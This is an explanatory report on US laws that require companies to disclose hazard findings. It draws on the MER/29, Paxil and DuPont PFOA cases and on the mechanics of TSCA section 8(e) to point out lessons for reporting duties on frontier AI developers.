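# Laws that require companies to disclose hidden hazard findings, and their lessons for AI developers

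## Why governments began to require disclosure

Hazard disclosure laws require companies to tell a government agency, and sometimes the public, about hazard findings, which are information from tests, studies or experience that their products may cause serious harm. In the United States such laws cover chemicals, medicines and medical devices. Since 2025 a few laws have applied part of the same idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The chemical and medical laws are decades old, so people drafting AI rules can study their long record of filings, fines and evasions to see which kinds of requirements worked.

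### The information gap

Regulators seldom test products themselves. The company decides which tests to run, pays for them, sees the raw results and writes the summary that goes to the agency. Doctors, customers and people living near the factory usually see less, perhaps only the label and whatever the company chooses to publish. The company therefore knows the most about a danger, but loses sales if others learn of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2013) wrote in a memorandum on its case against the chemical company DuPont that it relies on companies' reports to learn of potential risks, and that a missing report impairs its ability to act on them.

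DuPont began using PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) to make Teflon products in West Virginia in 1951. According to EPA, the company had evidence in 1981 that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their unborn children, but the agency learned of it only in 2001, from a lawyer who was suing DuPont. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, then the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained (EPA 2005). The trade magazine ENR quoted the company as settling "without any admission of liability".

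The second case concerns paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Paxil. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) recounts that a company trial in adolescents failed to show that the drug worked, and that a 1998 internal memo called it "commercially unacceptable" to say so. A 2001 journal article nevertheless presented the drug as safe and effective for adolescents. The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, according to *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (Retraction Watch, 2025).

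Around 1960, the William S. Merrell Company sought approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for two drugs, thalidomide and MER/29. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the US application because the doctors' reports Merrell submitted were more testimonial than clinical and did not support the company's claims, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). MER/29, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reached the market, but Merrell withdrew it in April 1962 after patients developed cataracts.

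### What Merrell knew about MER/29

Hundreds of patients sued over MER/29, and the trials revealed the company's internal papers. *Sidney Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc.* (Friendly, 1967), a federal appeals court opinion, reviews them in detail.

Before the drug went on sale, Merrell and its collaborators had run 246 experiments on 3,907 animals and given it to more than 2,000 patients. The FDA could judge this work only from the write-up. A laboratory technician testified that Merrell's director of biological science had told her to alter a graph of monkeys' weights by raising the figure for an animal that had lost a quarter of its weight and entering weights for other monkeys for two weeks after their autopsies. She complained but made the changes, and the graph would have looked ordinary to a reader at the FDA.

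Merrell began selling the drug in June 1960. In January 1961 a rival, Merck, told Merrell that Merck's test animals had developed cataracts on the drug. Merrell sent a team to Merck's laboratory and decided to repeat the experiment, but told neither the FDA nor doctors. This broke no reporting rule, because the rules covered only experiments in the manufacturer's own laboratory and those of investigators to whom it had supplied the drug. Merck's experiment fell outside them because Merck had borrowed a sample and then made its own supply. By March 1961 some 300,000 people had used the drug. Merrell's repeat experiment took until October, when its dogs also developed cataracts and the Mayo Clinic reported cataracts in patients.

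A memorandum from that March shows the incentive unusually plainly. A Merrell vice president had 51 reports of thinning hair among users and felt "morally and legally bound" to add a warning to the drug's literature. He explained that the company had changed nothing until then because "we were afraid to 'stir the pot' in Washington", where the FDA might reopen the whole approval. His superiors agreed to the warning but, with sales in mind, cut a colleague's proposed mention of changes in the hair's colour and texture, which another vice president thought sounded "rather frightening".

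The sources disagree about how much of this was dishonest. Friendly's court found no proof that top management knew of the altered data, and it thought that treating Merck's result as conclusive would have been irresponsible. The dogs were beagles, a breed prone to cataracts, and the two managers who made the decision kept taking MER/29 themselves. The court let Sidney Roginsky keep $17,500 in compensation but struck out $100,000 in punitive damages. But in *Christofferson v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals*, the California Court of Appeal described another MER/29 case as one of "knowing suppression, and even falsification by the manufacturer". *Statins* (Junod, 2007), by the FDA's historian, also traces the withdrawal to falsified data that left out cataracts in rats and dogs.

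The case for a legal duty to report holds under either account. Even if the managers were sincere, they were judging an ambiguous result about a product they had strong reasons to believe in, and nobody without a stake in the answer could examine the evidence. A duty to report gives all or part of that judgement to an agency that does not sell the drug.

Governments could instead leave the matter to lawsuits. Friendly leaned that way on deterrence, arguing that criminal penalties and heavy compensatory damages should be enough to keep drug makers careful, and that punitive awards in hundreds of suits could destroy a company over one error. But damages arrive late. Roginsky began taking MER/29 in February 1961, the month after Merck's warning, and the appeals court decided his claim in 1967. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same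 complaint about early internet security, where litigation became the default remedy because there were no rules, and was "inherently reactive and piecemeal".

### Three kinds of duty

Legislators have tried three designs, which differ in what sets the duty off.

A finding-triggered duty begins when a company learns of a danger, even if no one has been harmed. The main American example is Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which requires a company to inform EPA immediately when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. An event-triggered duty begins when a harm or a defined incident has occurred. For example, drug makers must report adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a medical product, whether or not the product caused them. A registration duty requires a company to list a study publicly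 before anyone knows its results, and usually to post the results afterwards.

Suppose a company develops a spray for sealing bathroom tiles. In January its laboratory starts a study in which rats breathe the mist, and by July the rats have scarred lungs. The spray goes on sale the following January. Two years later, doctors begin to see lung disease in people who used it.

| Duty | What it would catch | What it would miss |
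|---|---|---|
| Finding-triggered | The scarred lungs, six months before the first sale | The whole danger, if the company never ran the study or judged the scarring too slight to report |
| Event-triggered | The users' lung disease, even if the rats had stayed healthy | Everything before the first injury, and any disease that doctors put down to smoking or age |
| Registration | The existence of the rat study, and so the gap if no result follows | Chance discoveries, and any test that the registration rules do not cover |

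All the weak points in the table also appear in the MER/29 case. Roginsky was 60 when he began taking the drug, and the medical experts at his trial could not agree whether the drug or his age had caused his cataracts. A single doctor with a single patient would have had even less evidence. A disclosure duty triggered by a finding would have helped in January 1961 only if it covered other companies' experiments and Merrell's managers had accepted that results in beagles were relevant to people.

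A duty to report only what a company finds has a further weakness. An agency that receives no report about the tile spray cannot tell whether the company found nothing, looked for nothing or kept the result to itself. Registering studies partly solves this, because anyone who checks can see an entry without a result. But this works only for formal, planned studies, so an engineer who notices something odd while working on another problem has no registry entry to complete.

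### The order in which the laws came

Until the late 1930s, American drug makers had no legal obligation to show that a drug was safe before selling it. That changed after a medicine killed 107 people. In the 1950s, the FDA worked with pharmacists, medical record librarians and later the American Medical Association on a voluntary programme for reporting drug reactions, according to its timeline.

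Mandatory reporting of adverse drug events grew out of the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed unanimously in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market, but some Americans took it anyway, and FDA's history of the law links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States. Under the amendments, a new drug needed FDA's explicit approval, whereas previously an application could take effect automatically. Manufacturers also had to keep records of adverse events and, according to FDA's summary, report them promptly.

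The new rules might not have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that they would not have. They say laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and an application of normal size might have included too few newborns to show it. If they are right, this weakens the case for relying on testing before approval more than the case for adverse-event reporting, which exists to catch harms that tests fail to predict. It also shows a limit of every disclosure law, since a company cannot disclose a finding that nobody has made.

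TSCA followed in 1976. Its section 8(e) created a duty to report that is triggered when a company finds a hazard. DuPont's data on pregnant workers date from 1981, when the duty had been law for about five years, so the PFOA affair did not inspire the statute but is evidence about how well it worked.

Trial registration was the last of the medical disclosure duties to become compulsory. Researchers had been asking for trial registries since the 1970s, mainly because of publication bias, the distortion that arises when favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK over paroxetine, and the company agreed in a settlement to post summaries of its trial results online, as *Reporting bias in medical research* describes. In 2007 Congress made it mandatory to post results for many trials.

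Laws that require frontier developers to report on safety date from 2025. California's SB 53, for example, requires them to report defined types of critical safety incident to the state. These laws respond to the same information gap as earlier disclosure laws. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely determine from what AI companies publish "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

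The comparison with older industries can mislead, however. Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from the tobacco and oil companies but do not assume that AI firms share those companies' motives. They also cite several unwelcome results that AI developers published voluntarily in 2025, including OpenAI's statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. But Merrell also reported some bad news about MER/29, telling the FDA about the thinning hair in April 1961 while withholding Merck's cataract result. Voluntary disclosure is useful, but a company can stop whenever it wants, and outsiders cannot see what it leaves out.

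### Four questions for judging a remedy

A disclosure law can fail at four points: companies may not comply, the agency may learn nothing new, others may be unable to use the information, or no one's decisions may change. A single verdict of "worked" or "did not work" does not show where the law failed.

Compliance is often harder to measure than it seems. When a law requires companies to report only if they find a hazard, an agency can't tell from the reports it receives how many it should have received, because the findings are in company files. EPA's case against DuPont began with documents from a private lawsuit, and counting filings would not have revealed that any were missing.

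Whether a finding is new to the agency matters because a company can file a great deal that the agency already knows, or withhold a finding and claim that it added nothing to what the agency knew. DuPont argued that it had already given EPA similar data from laboratory animals and that the 1981 results merely confirmed them. EPA replied that it had no human data on the point.

How useful a disclosure is depends on who receives it. When New York sued over paroxetine (Paxil), a GSK spokeswoman said that the FDA and regulators worldwide had all the company's studies, according to PBS (2004). Even if that was true, it did little to help a doctor who had read only the favourable article, and American sales of Paxil for children and adolescents came to $55 million in 2002. Chemical reports raise a similar problem, because companies may ask EPA to keep parts of them from the public as confidential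 business information (trade secrets). DuPont did so for the names of the chemicals in three rat studies that it submitted late. Without the names, an outside toxicologist cannot tell which chemical poses the hazard.

The last question, about decisions, is the one that matters to patients and neighbours, and the MER/29 case gives a rough idea of how much difference a report can make. For nine months after Merck's warning, the FDA did not know about it and the drug's label did not mention cataracts. On October 18, 1961, Merrell told the agency about the cataracts in patients and proposed a mild letter to doctors. The FDA demanded the case records, all the animal data and a stronger letter, which went to every doctor in the country on December 1. Merrell took the drug off the market the following April.

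## How the duty to report chemical risks works

Section 8(e) of TSCA is a single sentence covering anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical commercially. Anyone covered who "obtains" information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a "substantial risk of injury to health or the environment" must "immediately inform" the head of EPA, unless they have "actual knowledge" that EPA has already been "adequately informed". The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) reprints the full text. Each quoted phrase requires the company to make a judgement, and EPA has spent decades explaining how it interprets them.

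### Guidance in place of a rule

The duty took effect on January 1, 1977, without EPA having to write a regulation first. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, prepared in 2026 to renew the agency's authority to collect the notices, describes the provision as "self-activating". EPA did not publish its final policy statement until March 1978, so for more than fourteen months companies had at most a draft explanation of their legal duty.

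EPA gave more guidance in its *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting Guide* (1991), written to help companies decide what to send. The guide grew out of hypothetical cases that the chemical industry's trade association had put to the agency, according to *Revamping TSCA Section 8(e)* (2026) by Berger and Estreicher, two lawyers who advise chemical companies. Also in 1991, EPA invited companies to audit their old files, and the companies' questions exposed weaknesses in its policy on environmental contamination. EPA suspended that part of the policy in June 1991 and didn't settle on a replacement until it issued *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), which is still the main guidance.

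The 2003 guidance also extended the deadline from 15 working days (three weeks), which was how EPA had interpreted "immediately," to 30 calendar days. Companies had asked for more time, and federal paperwork rules discourage agencies from demanding a written answer in under 30 days. EPA conceded that the statute would have justified a shorter limit but thought the delay would do no harm. Companies must still report emergencies, such as a toxic spill that threatens people, by telephone as soon as they know of them.

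None of this guidance is binding. A company breaks the law by withholding substantial-risk information, but not merely by departing from EPA's advice on what counts as such information. Following the advice does not guarantee legal safety either, because EPA reserves the right to revise it without notice. Many of the 49 companies and trade associations that commented on a 1993 draft disliked this uncertainty and asked for "bright lines" and a decision tree. Their complaint has some merit, since a vague duty is hard to obey and enforce. But a fixed list drawn up in 1977 would have left out hazards nobody had yet thought of. EPA compromised by adding numerical benchmarks for some kinds of evidence and keeping the general standard for everything else.

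### Who must report, and when a company "obtains" information

The duty applies to manufacturers, importers, processors and distributors. EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* allows no exemption for small businesses, small volumes, chemicals made only for export, or research and development. In practice, about 35 companies a year submit nearly all the notices, mainly because large firms can afford the toxicity tests that produce reportable results.

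The duty does not cover two groups that may know a good deal about a chemical's risks. Contract laboratories and consultants do not have to tell EPA what they find, because they do not make or sell the chemical, and their clients must report instead. A company that has stopped making and selling a chemical does not have to report what it learns afterwards, according to EPA's archived page *Reporting Requirements*. This gap is odd, since the product may remain in homes and rivers for years. Anyone outside the duty can send EPA a voluntary "For Your Information" notice, but the agency receives only about five a year.

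A person obtains information when they first have it or know of it. For a company, EPA counts the deadline from when any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of the information has it. The deadline therefore runs from when a staff toxicologist reads a worrying result, even if the directors hear about it two months later. The source of the result makes no difference, so a rule of this kind would have covered Merck's 1961 warning to Merrell about cataracts.

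Companies do not have to search for dangers or go to great lengths to acquire data. But they are also treated as knowing anything a prudent person in the same position would be expected to know. EPA's frequent questions page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, says that negligence or "intentional avoidance of information" is no excuse, so a manager cannot escape the duty by leaving a laboratory report unopened.

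### How much evidence is enough

EPA tells companies not to wait for proof. The evidence must "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical", but it need not establish how large the risk is. Preliminary results, draft reports and range-finding studies (small experiments that help researchers choose doses for a larger one) can be enough. A company may consider whether other evidence supports a test-tube result before deciding whether to report it. Computer modelling alone does not trigger the duty.

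Evidence from outside the laboratory usually has to show a pattern, such as the same illness among workers who handle the same chemical. However, a single case of cancer, birth defects or death is enough if it strongly implicates one chemical or a few. Weak evidence that might not be reportable alone could be reportable when combined with other findings. EPA gives the example of workers who feel dizzy at a plant whose product has shown signs of causing nerve damage in early experiments.

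EPA says that when a company decides whether to report an animal study, it should not consider whether it thinks the results matter for people. This is perhaps the most important instruction in the guidance, because doubting that the results apply to people is the easiest way for a company to talk itself out of reporting. Under section 8(e), a company could mention a doubt like the one about Merrell's cataract-prone beagles in its notice, but EPA would not accept the doubt as a reason not to report.

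### What makes a risk "substantial"

EPA defines a substantial risk as one "of considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. Companies must consider both seriousness and exposure, but exposure matters less when the effect is more serious. They may not weigh the chemical's economic or social benefits against the danger.

The most serious effects are cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and serious or prolonged incapacitation. For these, the chemical's presence in commerce is enough evidence of exposure, even if the company argues that all its customers wear gloves.

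Lower down, exposure can decide the matter. EPA's advice on acute poisoning uses the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a test, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight:

| LD50 when swallowed | LD50 through the skin | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Below 200 | Yes, whatever the exposure |
| 50 to 500 | 200 to 2,000 | Depends on actual or potential exposure |
| Above 500 | Above 2,000 | Not normally |

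Environmental effects are reportable only when there is some prospect of significant exposure. For example, suppose a chemical builds up in fish to more than 5,000 times its concentration in the water within 30 days. The company should report this if the chemical could also become widespread in the environment and has a harmful effect that is more than trivial. Contamination of soil or water is reportable when it is widespread, previously unsuspected and likely to expose people or wildlife to a chemical known to cause serious harm. Companies generally don't have to report contamination at or below an official safety benchmark, such as a drinking-water limit.

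### The exception for what EPA already knows

The last clause of section 8(e) limits duplicate reports to EPA. A company does not have to report information it learned entirely from a scientific journal, a US news report or an EPA study. It also does not have to file twice if it must report the same information under another law that EPA administers and does so within set time limits. Reporting to another authority is often not enough. For example, EPA refused to exempt reports of contaminated products made to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because that agency covers only consumer safety and could not address risks to factory workers or rivers.

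Companies can most easily abuse the exception by claiming that a new result merely confirms an old one. EPA accepts that claim only if the new result substantially duplicates a well-established effect, and it lists the details to compare, including the dose, species, sex, route of exposure and severity. If EPA knows that a chemical damages rats' livers at a high dose, a study finding the same damage at a tenth of that dose is new information. Evidence from people is also new information when the agency has only animal data, as EPA argued in the DuPont case.

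### Personal liability and the internal procedure

Section 8(e) applies to individuals as well as companies. Officers and employees who can understand the significance of a finding have their own duty to get it to EPA. Failing to report can lead to civil penalties and possibly criminal prosecution, and the government can ask a court to order the company to hand over the information.

Taken literally, this would have every worried chemist writing to Washington. EPA avoids that by letting a company take over its employees' duty if it sets up an internal reporting procedure, publicises it among staff and actually uses it. The procedure must:

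- specify what employees have to report
- explain how to prepare a report and whom to give it to
- state the federal penalties for failing to report
- provide for telling the employee promptly, in writing, whether the company sent the information to EPA

If the company decides not to report, it must also remind the employee of the right to go directly to EPA, which section 23 of TSCA protects. An employee who has used the company's reporting procedure has met the legal duty, but the officers who run the reporting system remain personally liable for what the company does with the information. At a company without such a procedure, an employee who tells a supervisor remains responsible until EPA has the finding.

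This arrangement gives both staff and the company a reason to use the procedure. Staff gain legal protection by reporting findings internally, and the company gains control over what it sends to the regulator. But each time the company decides not to report a finding, it must give a written record of that decision to an employee who understands the finding and may lawfully take it to the regulator. The procedure then depends on that employee's willingness to report, which is a weakness because they no longer have any legal duty to do so, even if they disagree with the decision.

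### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an industrial solvent and pays an outside laboratory to test it on pregnant rats. At the highest dose, significantly more pups have malformed skeletons than in the untreated group, and the mothers lost weight. Routine blood tests also show small amounts of the solvent in the company's workers, far below the level in the rats. None of these results have been published.

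The company has to report the rat study. It sells the solvent, and it obtained the result when its toxicologist read the laboratory's draft. A controlled animal experiment is the kind of evidence EPA has in mind, and EPA presumes exposure for certain effects, including birth defects. The company would have to report even if its managers objected that the dose was unrealistically high or that the pups suffered only because their mothers were ill. The guidance sets no dose above which birth defects stop counting, and EPA wants significant developmental effects reported "regardless of the level of maternal toxicity".

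The workers' blood tests therefore don't affect whether the rat study is reportable. But once a company knows that a chemical can cause serious harm, it must also report new evidence that people have absorbed the chemical, if EPA did not know of exposure at that level. The company should send EPA both sets of results.

If the other facts were the same but the laboratory had found that a single swallowed dose of 300 milligrams per kilogram killed half the rats, instead of finding malformed pups, the result would fall in the middle row of the table. Whether the company had to report it would then depend on exposure. The company could argue against reporting if there were only traces in the blood of a few workers, but withholding the result would be much harder to justify if thousands of people handled the solvent without protection. The company's estimate of exposure, which was irrelevant to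 the birth defects, could therefore determine whether EPA learns of the result.

### From the laboratory to the public database

In the original example, if the toxicologist reads the draft on March 2, EPA must receive the notice by April 1. The toxicologist sends the result to the official named in the company's procedure, and managers decide whether it meets the standard. EPA estimates that each notice takes a company about 49 hours, nearly all of it spent by managers evaluating the data.

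The notice identifies the sender and the solvent, summarises the malformations and gives the source of the data. The company does not have to calculate how many people the solvent might harm. It files through EPA's electronic portal, as almost all companies now do. It must report any relevant follow-up results within 30 days of obtaining them.

A company that wants to keep part of the notice secret as confidential business information must justify the claim and supply a second copy for the public with those parts removed. Health and safety studies generally do not qualify for protection, and EPA treats the chemical's identity as part of the study. Companies can still claim protection for details that would reveal how they make a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. EPA suggests that some companies could ask to conceal their own name instead of the chemical's, which would let outside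 scientists see which substance is dangerous.

EPA loads the notice into an internal system, where risk assessors with the right clearance can read it immediately. Staff record the type of test, the dose, the species and the effect. A contractor may also summarise the study if the notice contains enough detail, but many notices do not. EPA (2022) describes some as short memos with very preliminary data, often on substances not yet in commercial production.

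Every notice then receives a screening-level evaluation, which helps EPA decide which cases deserve a closer look and whether to alert other agencies. The screening is not a risk assessment, and EPA says it does not consider other toxicity data on the chemical or information about exposure. If so, the person screening the solvent notice would look at the malformed pups without comparing the rats' dose with the amount in the workers' blood. The agency budgets about seven hours of staff time for each electronic notice, including processing and answering questions. This adds up to fewer than 4,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs.

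Receiving section 8(e) information "does not necessarily trigger immediate regulatory action", according to the Federal Register notice. EPA may order more tests, include the study in a full risk evaluation or issue a warning. It may also use the result to judge a new chemical that has a similar structure and no data of its own, so a company's report can affect decisions about a different product years later. EPA says many companies have told it that they warned workers, changed labels or stopped production because of the data they reported. It gives no figures, and some of those companies might have acted without a reporting law.

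Finally, EPA posts the version of the notice without trade secrets on ChemView, its public database, though TSCA does not require it to. One employee did most of this work by hand, and after that person retired in December 2018, regular publication lapsed until January 2022. EPA points out that the public could still request notices from its document centre during those three years, but a worker who had never heard of the rat study would have had little reason to ask.

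### Guidance that EPA admits is out of date

When EPA consulted companies about renewing the reporting programme, the manufacturer 3M complained that the guidance was confusing and outdated. EPA agreed that its published documents "are out-of-date" and promised a draft replacement for public comment in 2026. It plans to merge the existing documents into one, explain how companies should treat results from newer test methods, and clarify how much hazard and exposure make non-emergency contamination reportable.

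Even the deadline for reporting such contamination is unclear. EPA's page of frequent questions gives companies 30 days and its page on how to report gives them 90, though the agency last updated both on the same day in July 2025. Berger and Estreicher list further problems, including data from abroad and the lack of numerical thresholds for many kinds of test. They also raise the possibility of a formal rule, which would give companies the certainty they asked for in 1993. Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) reported in May that other lawyers saw the consultation as a chance to clear up such ambiguities.

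By June 2026, no draft had appeared on EPA's list of *Guidance Documents on Substantial Risk Notifications under TSCA*, and the newest item was still a correction from 2005.

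## What chemical companies reported and what they withheld

Companies have filed many notices despite the unsettled guidance. EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, the statement it prepared to justify renewing the programme. That is about 515 a year, similar to the average of 552 a year from 2022 to 2024.

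Companies sent some of these notices years late, and only after EPA offered a steep discount on the fines, so a large total does not show that companies obey the law.

About 35 companies file in a typical year, and they send about 16 notices each. The cost of toxicity tests partly explains why so few companies file, but companies can notice illness among their workers without running tests. Given how broad the duty is, the small number of filers may mean that many firms have never heard of section 8(e) or don't connect it with what they see in their factories. The warnings EPA receives depend on how a few dozen companies interpret the law, and a misreading by one of them can keep many studies from the agency.

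### The Compliance Audit Program

By 1991, EPA's enforcement cases suggested that some companies were misreading the reporting requirement. They would take a serious result, such as tumours in rats, weigh it against everything else they knew about the chemical, and decide that there was no real risk to report. EPA wanted to see the result before anyone did that weighing. Companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, and that penalties were now so high that nobody would dare to search old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation, but it reduced the penalties for companies that reported their own violations.

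EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) offered companies capped penalties for studies they had failed to report on time. A company had three months, until May 2, to sign up, and then had to search its files for such studies. It would pay $15,000 for each study it handed over that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for each of the others, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA gave up any further penalty for the late reporting of those studies. The company had to accept that each one was a violation, waive its right to a hearing and let EPA treat the studies as prior offences if it broke the rule again. EPA warned companies that did not sign up that it intended to pursue violations actively.

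The ordinary maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day a report was late, so a company that had withheld an animal study for ten years could in theory have owed more than $90 million for it, instead of the discounted $6,000. The cap also gave companies with a large backlog a reason to report all of it, because they paid nothing more after the first 167 animal studies or 67 human studies.

EPA first set a deadline of October 29, 1991, but soon agreed to consider extensions for companies with a large volume of records. It urged these companies to send studies as they found them, and said it would look unfavourably on extension requests from any company that had sent nothing by the end of November.

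By 1996 EPA had settled with 123 companies, and several of them paid the maximum penalty of $1 million. Under the programme's terms, each company that paid the maximum must have submitted at least 67 late studies, or at least 167 if none involved people. Compliance during the law's first fourteen years was therefore poor, even at companies that did a lot of testing.

The number of late studies is an imperfect measure of how much companies had withheld. A company that was unsure about a study could get immunity for $6,000, or for nothing once it had reached the cap, so cautious lawyers probably sent in some studies that did not meet the legal test. The number also leaves out anything withheld by companies that never joined, and those that did join decided for themselves which studies were reportable. EPA could still penalise them later for omitting a reportable study, but only if it learned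 that the study existed.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont took part in the programme and signed its settlement in October 1996. By then it had held its data on PFOA in pregnant workers for fifteen years. Submitting the data as a late study would have cost the company at most $15,000.

DuPont had collected the data deliberately. An exhibit list from EPA (2016) includes a 19-page proposal by the company's epidemiology section, dated April 13, 1981, to study pregnancy outcomes among employees at the Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The list also includes an outline of a blood sampling programme, dated the next day, and a study design for pregnant women. The results were available by June 15, the date from which EPA later counted the violation.

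DuPont also tested drinking water in homes and businesses near the plant. It had set a community guideline of one part of PFOA per billion parts of water. According to EPA, the company understood in 1987 that water in nearby homes exceeded this level, and confirmed it repeatedly in 1988 and 1991.

In May 1997, while overseeing the plant's hazardous waste permit, EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but left out the pregnancy data from the 1981 blood tests. EPA did not know anything was missing until March 6, 2001, when Robert Bilott, the lawyer suing DuPont over the drinking water, sent the agency documents he had obtained in the lawsuit.

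EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004, more than three years later. Within a month, DuPont had received blood test results for twelve people who lived near the plant. Their blood contained between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion of PFOA, compared with about 5 for the average American. DuPont did not send these results to EPA within the 30 days allowed, even though the agency was already pursuing it for withholding data on the same chemical. EPA again received them from Bilott.

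During settlement talks that winter, DuPont gave EPA blood results for ten more residents, along with 41 boxes of documents, without conceding that it had to report any of this. EPA had already seen most of the documents, but not three 1997 studies of rats that had inhaled related chemicals. It decided that DuPont should have reported those studies. This brought the case to eight counts, seven under section 8(e) and one under the law on hazardous waste.

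| Count | What EPA said DuPont withheld | How long | Penalty EPA calculated before settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies | 1981 to 2001 | $183.8 million at most |
| 2 | PFOA in household drinking water | EPA counted 1992 to 1996 | $1.04 million |
| 3 | The pregnancy data again, in reply to the 1997 request | 1997 to 2001 | $312,300 |
| 4 | Blood tests on twelve residents | Ten days in 2004 | $42,250 |
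| 5 | Blood tests on ten other residents | Less than three months | No separate figure |
| 6 to 8 | Three inhalation studies on rats | 1997 to 2004 | About $4.5 million |

### Why $183.8 million became $10.25 million

The figure for the first count is the statutory daily maximum multiplied by 7,204 days. EPA explained in its settlement memorandum why it didn't expect to collect that much.

EPA's penalty policy allows the full daily rate only if the missing report directly disrupted the agency's ability to deal with a serious risk. Otherwise, the policy divides the amount by 30, which would have cut the penalty for the first count to $6.1 million. DuPont's argument that its data were merely confirmatory would have been relevant to whether the full rate applied. No administrative judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum for a section 8(e) violation.

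DuPont could also argue that EPA had sued too late, because federal civil penalties are subject to a five-year limit and EPA sued 23 years after the company obtained the data. EPA answered that the violation continued every day until the agency had the information. Even if a judge agreed, DuPont could argue that EPA should collect only for the last five years, which would have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million. If DuPont had won both this argument and the one about disruption, the first count would have been worth only about $550,000. EPA believed it would have won, but a $10 million penalty looks less lenient when compared with that figure than with $183.8 million.

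EPA's audit programme weakened its drinking-water count against DuPont. Between 1991 and 1996 the agency issued so many notices, letters, waivers and amendments that it was no longer clear whether companies had to report contamination during that period. DuPont claimed that EPA had waived enforcement altogether. The judge wrote that she was "having great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and EPA recognised that it might recover nothing on that count.

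A company that hides a finding for long enough can argue in its defence that the government acted too late, even though the company caused the delay by hiding the finding. The more important the finding is, the more the company may gain from this defence.

DuPont agreed to pay the $10.25 million and to spend $6.25 million on two projects. Of the project money, $5 million went to research on whether nine of its commercial products break down into PFOA, so the settlement paid for some new hazard information as well as punishing the failure to report the old. The other $1.25 million was to make chemistry teaching safer in schools in the county around the plant.

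### Was the penalty large enough?

The fine was more than ten times the largest EPA had previously obtained under section 8(e), but it looks small by other measures. It comes to about $1,400 for each day that DuPont withheld the pregnancy data. The company also agreed to pay at least $107.6 million to settle the residents' class action, according to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*. The Environmental Working Group (EWG), an advocacy organisation, put the maximum fine for the first three counts alone at $313 million.

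For deterrence, it matters most how the penalty compares with what the company earned from the product. EPA considered whether DuPont had profited from the violations and concluded that its economic benefit was much less than the penalty. But EPA used its standard methods for reporting cases, which probably count only small savings, since a report costs little to file. DuPont had far more at stake. It used PFOA to make its Teflon products throughout the twenty years, and earlier disclosure might have brought regulation, lawsuits or expensive changes at the plant. A penalty that leaves out the value of avoiding these consequences will seem affordable to any company with a successful product.

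EPA still expected the settlement to deter other companies. It reported a significant increase in section 8(e) notices and voluntary submissions after it filed the first complaint in 2004. Either the complaint or the new guidance EPA issued in 2003 could have prompted the increase.

In May 2006 DuPont told EPA that it had failed to submit 176 toxicity studies on rats. EPA decided that 57 of them met the test for substantial risk, and DuPont paid $3.3 million in 2010 to settle, as the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported. A DuPont spokesman acknowledged that the 2005 case had led to this one by revealing that the company had been using the wrong criteria to decide what to report.

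This explanation is hard to weigh. The guidance was confusing, and EPA concluded that 119 of the 176 studies were not reportable. But DuPont had been through an audit of its files in the 1990s. That audit began with EPA explaining in print how companies were wrongly discounting animal results, and DuPont had toxicologists and lawyers to read the explanation. Even if the company honestly misunderstood the rules, a misunderstanding that persisted after this and always led to fewer reports was not much better for the public than concealment. The other 57 studies equal about a tenth of the notices EPA now receives from all companies in a year.

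The 2010 settlement came to about $58,000 per violation, nearly ten times the price per animal study under the audit programme. Critics still thought it was too low. Rick Abraham, an environmental consultant who had worked with the steelworkers' union on PFOA in water, said the message to companies was "Get caught and it will cost you something", but not enough to stop them doing it again. The Center for Public Integrity also noted that the Energy Department had funded an $8.9 million project, led by DuPont, to make fuel from seaweed, a sum nearly as large as the record fine.

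By contrast, 3M, the maker of Scotchgard, told EPA in 1998 that a related chemical, PFOS, built up in blood, and sent rat studies that showed liver damage, according to a timeline from EWG. EPA began an audit of the company's studies the following year, and 3M submitted more toxicity data in 2001. Although 3M had given EPA some of the most important warnings it received about these chemicals, the company reached its own settlement with EPA over chemical reporting in 2006.

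### Reports without a chemical's name

The public may learn very little even when a notice reaches EPA. Like those in DuPont's three rat studies, the chemicals in the 2010 settlement were unnamed. EPA described them only as substances tested for possible use in products such as sealants, water repellents and paints.

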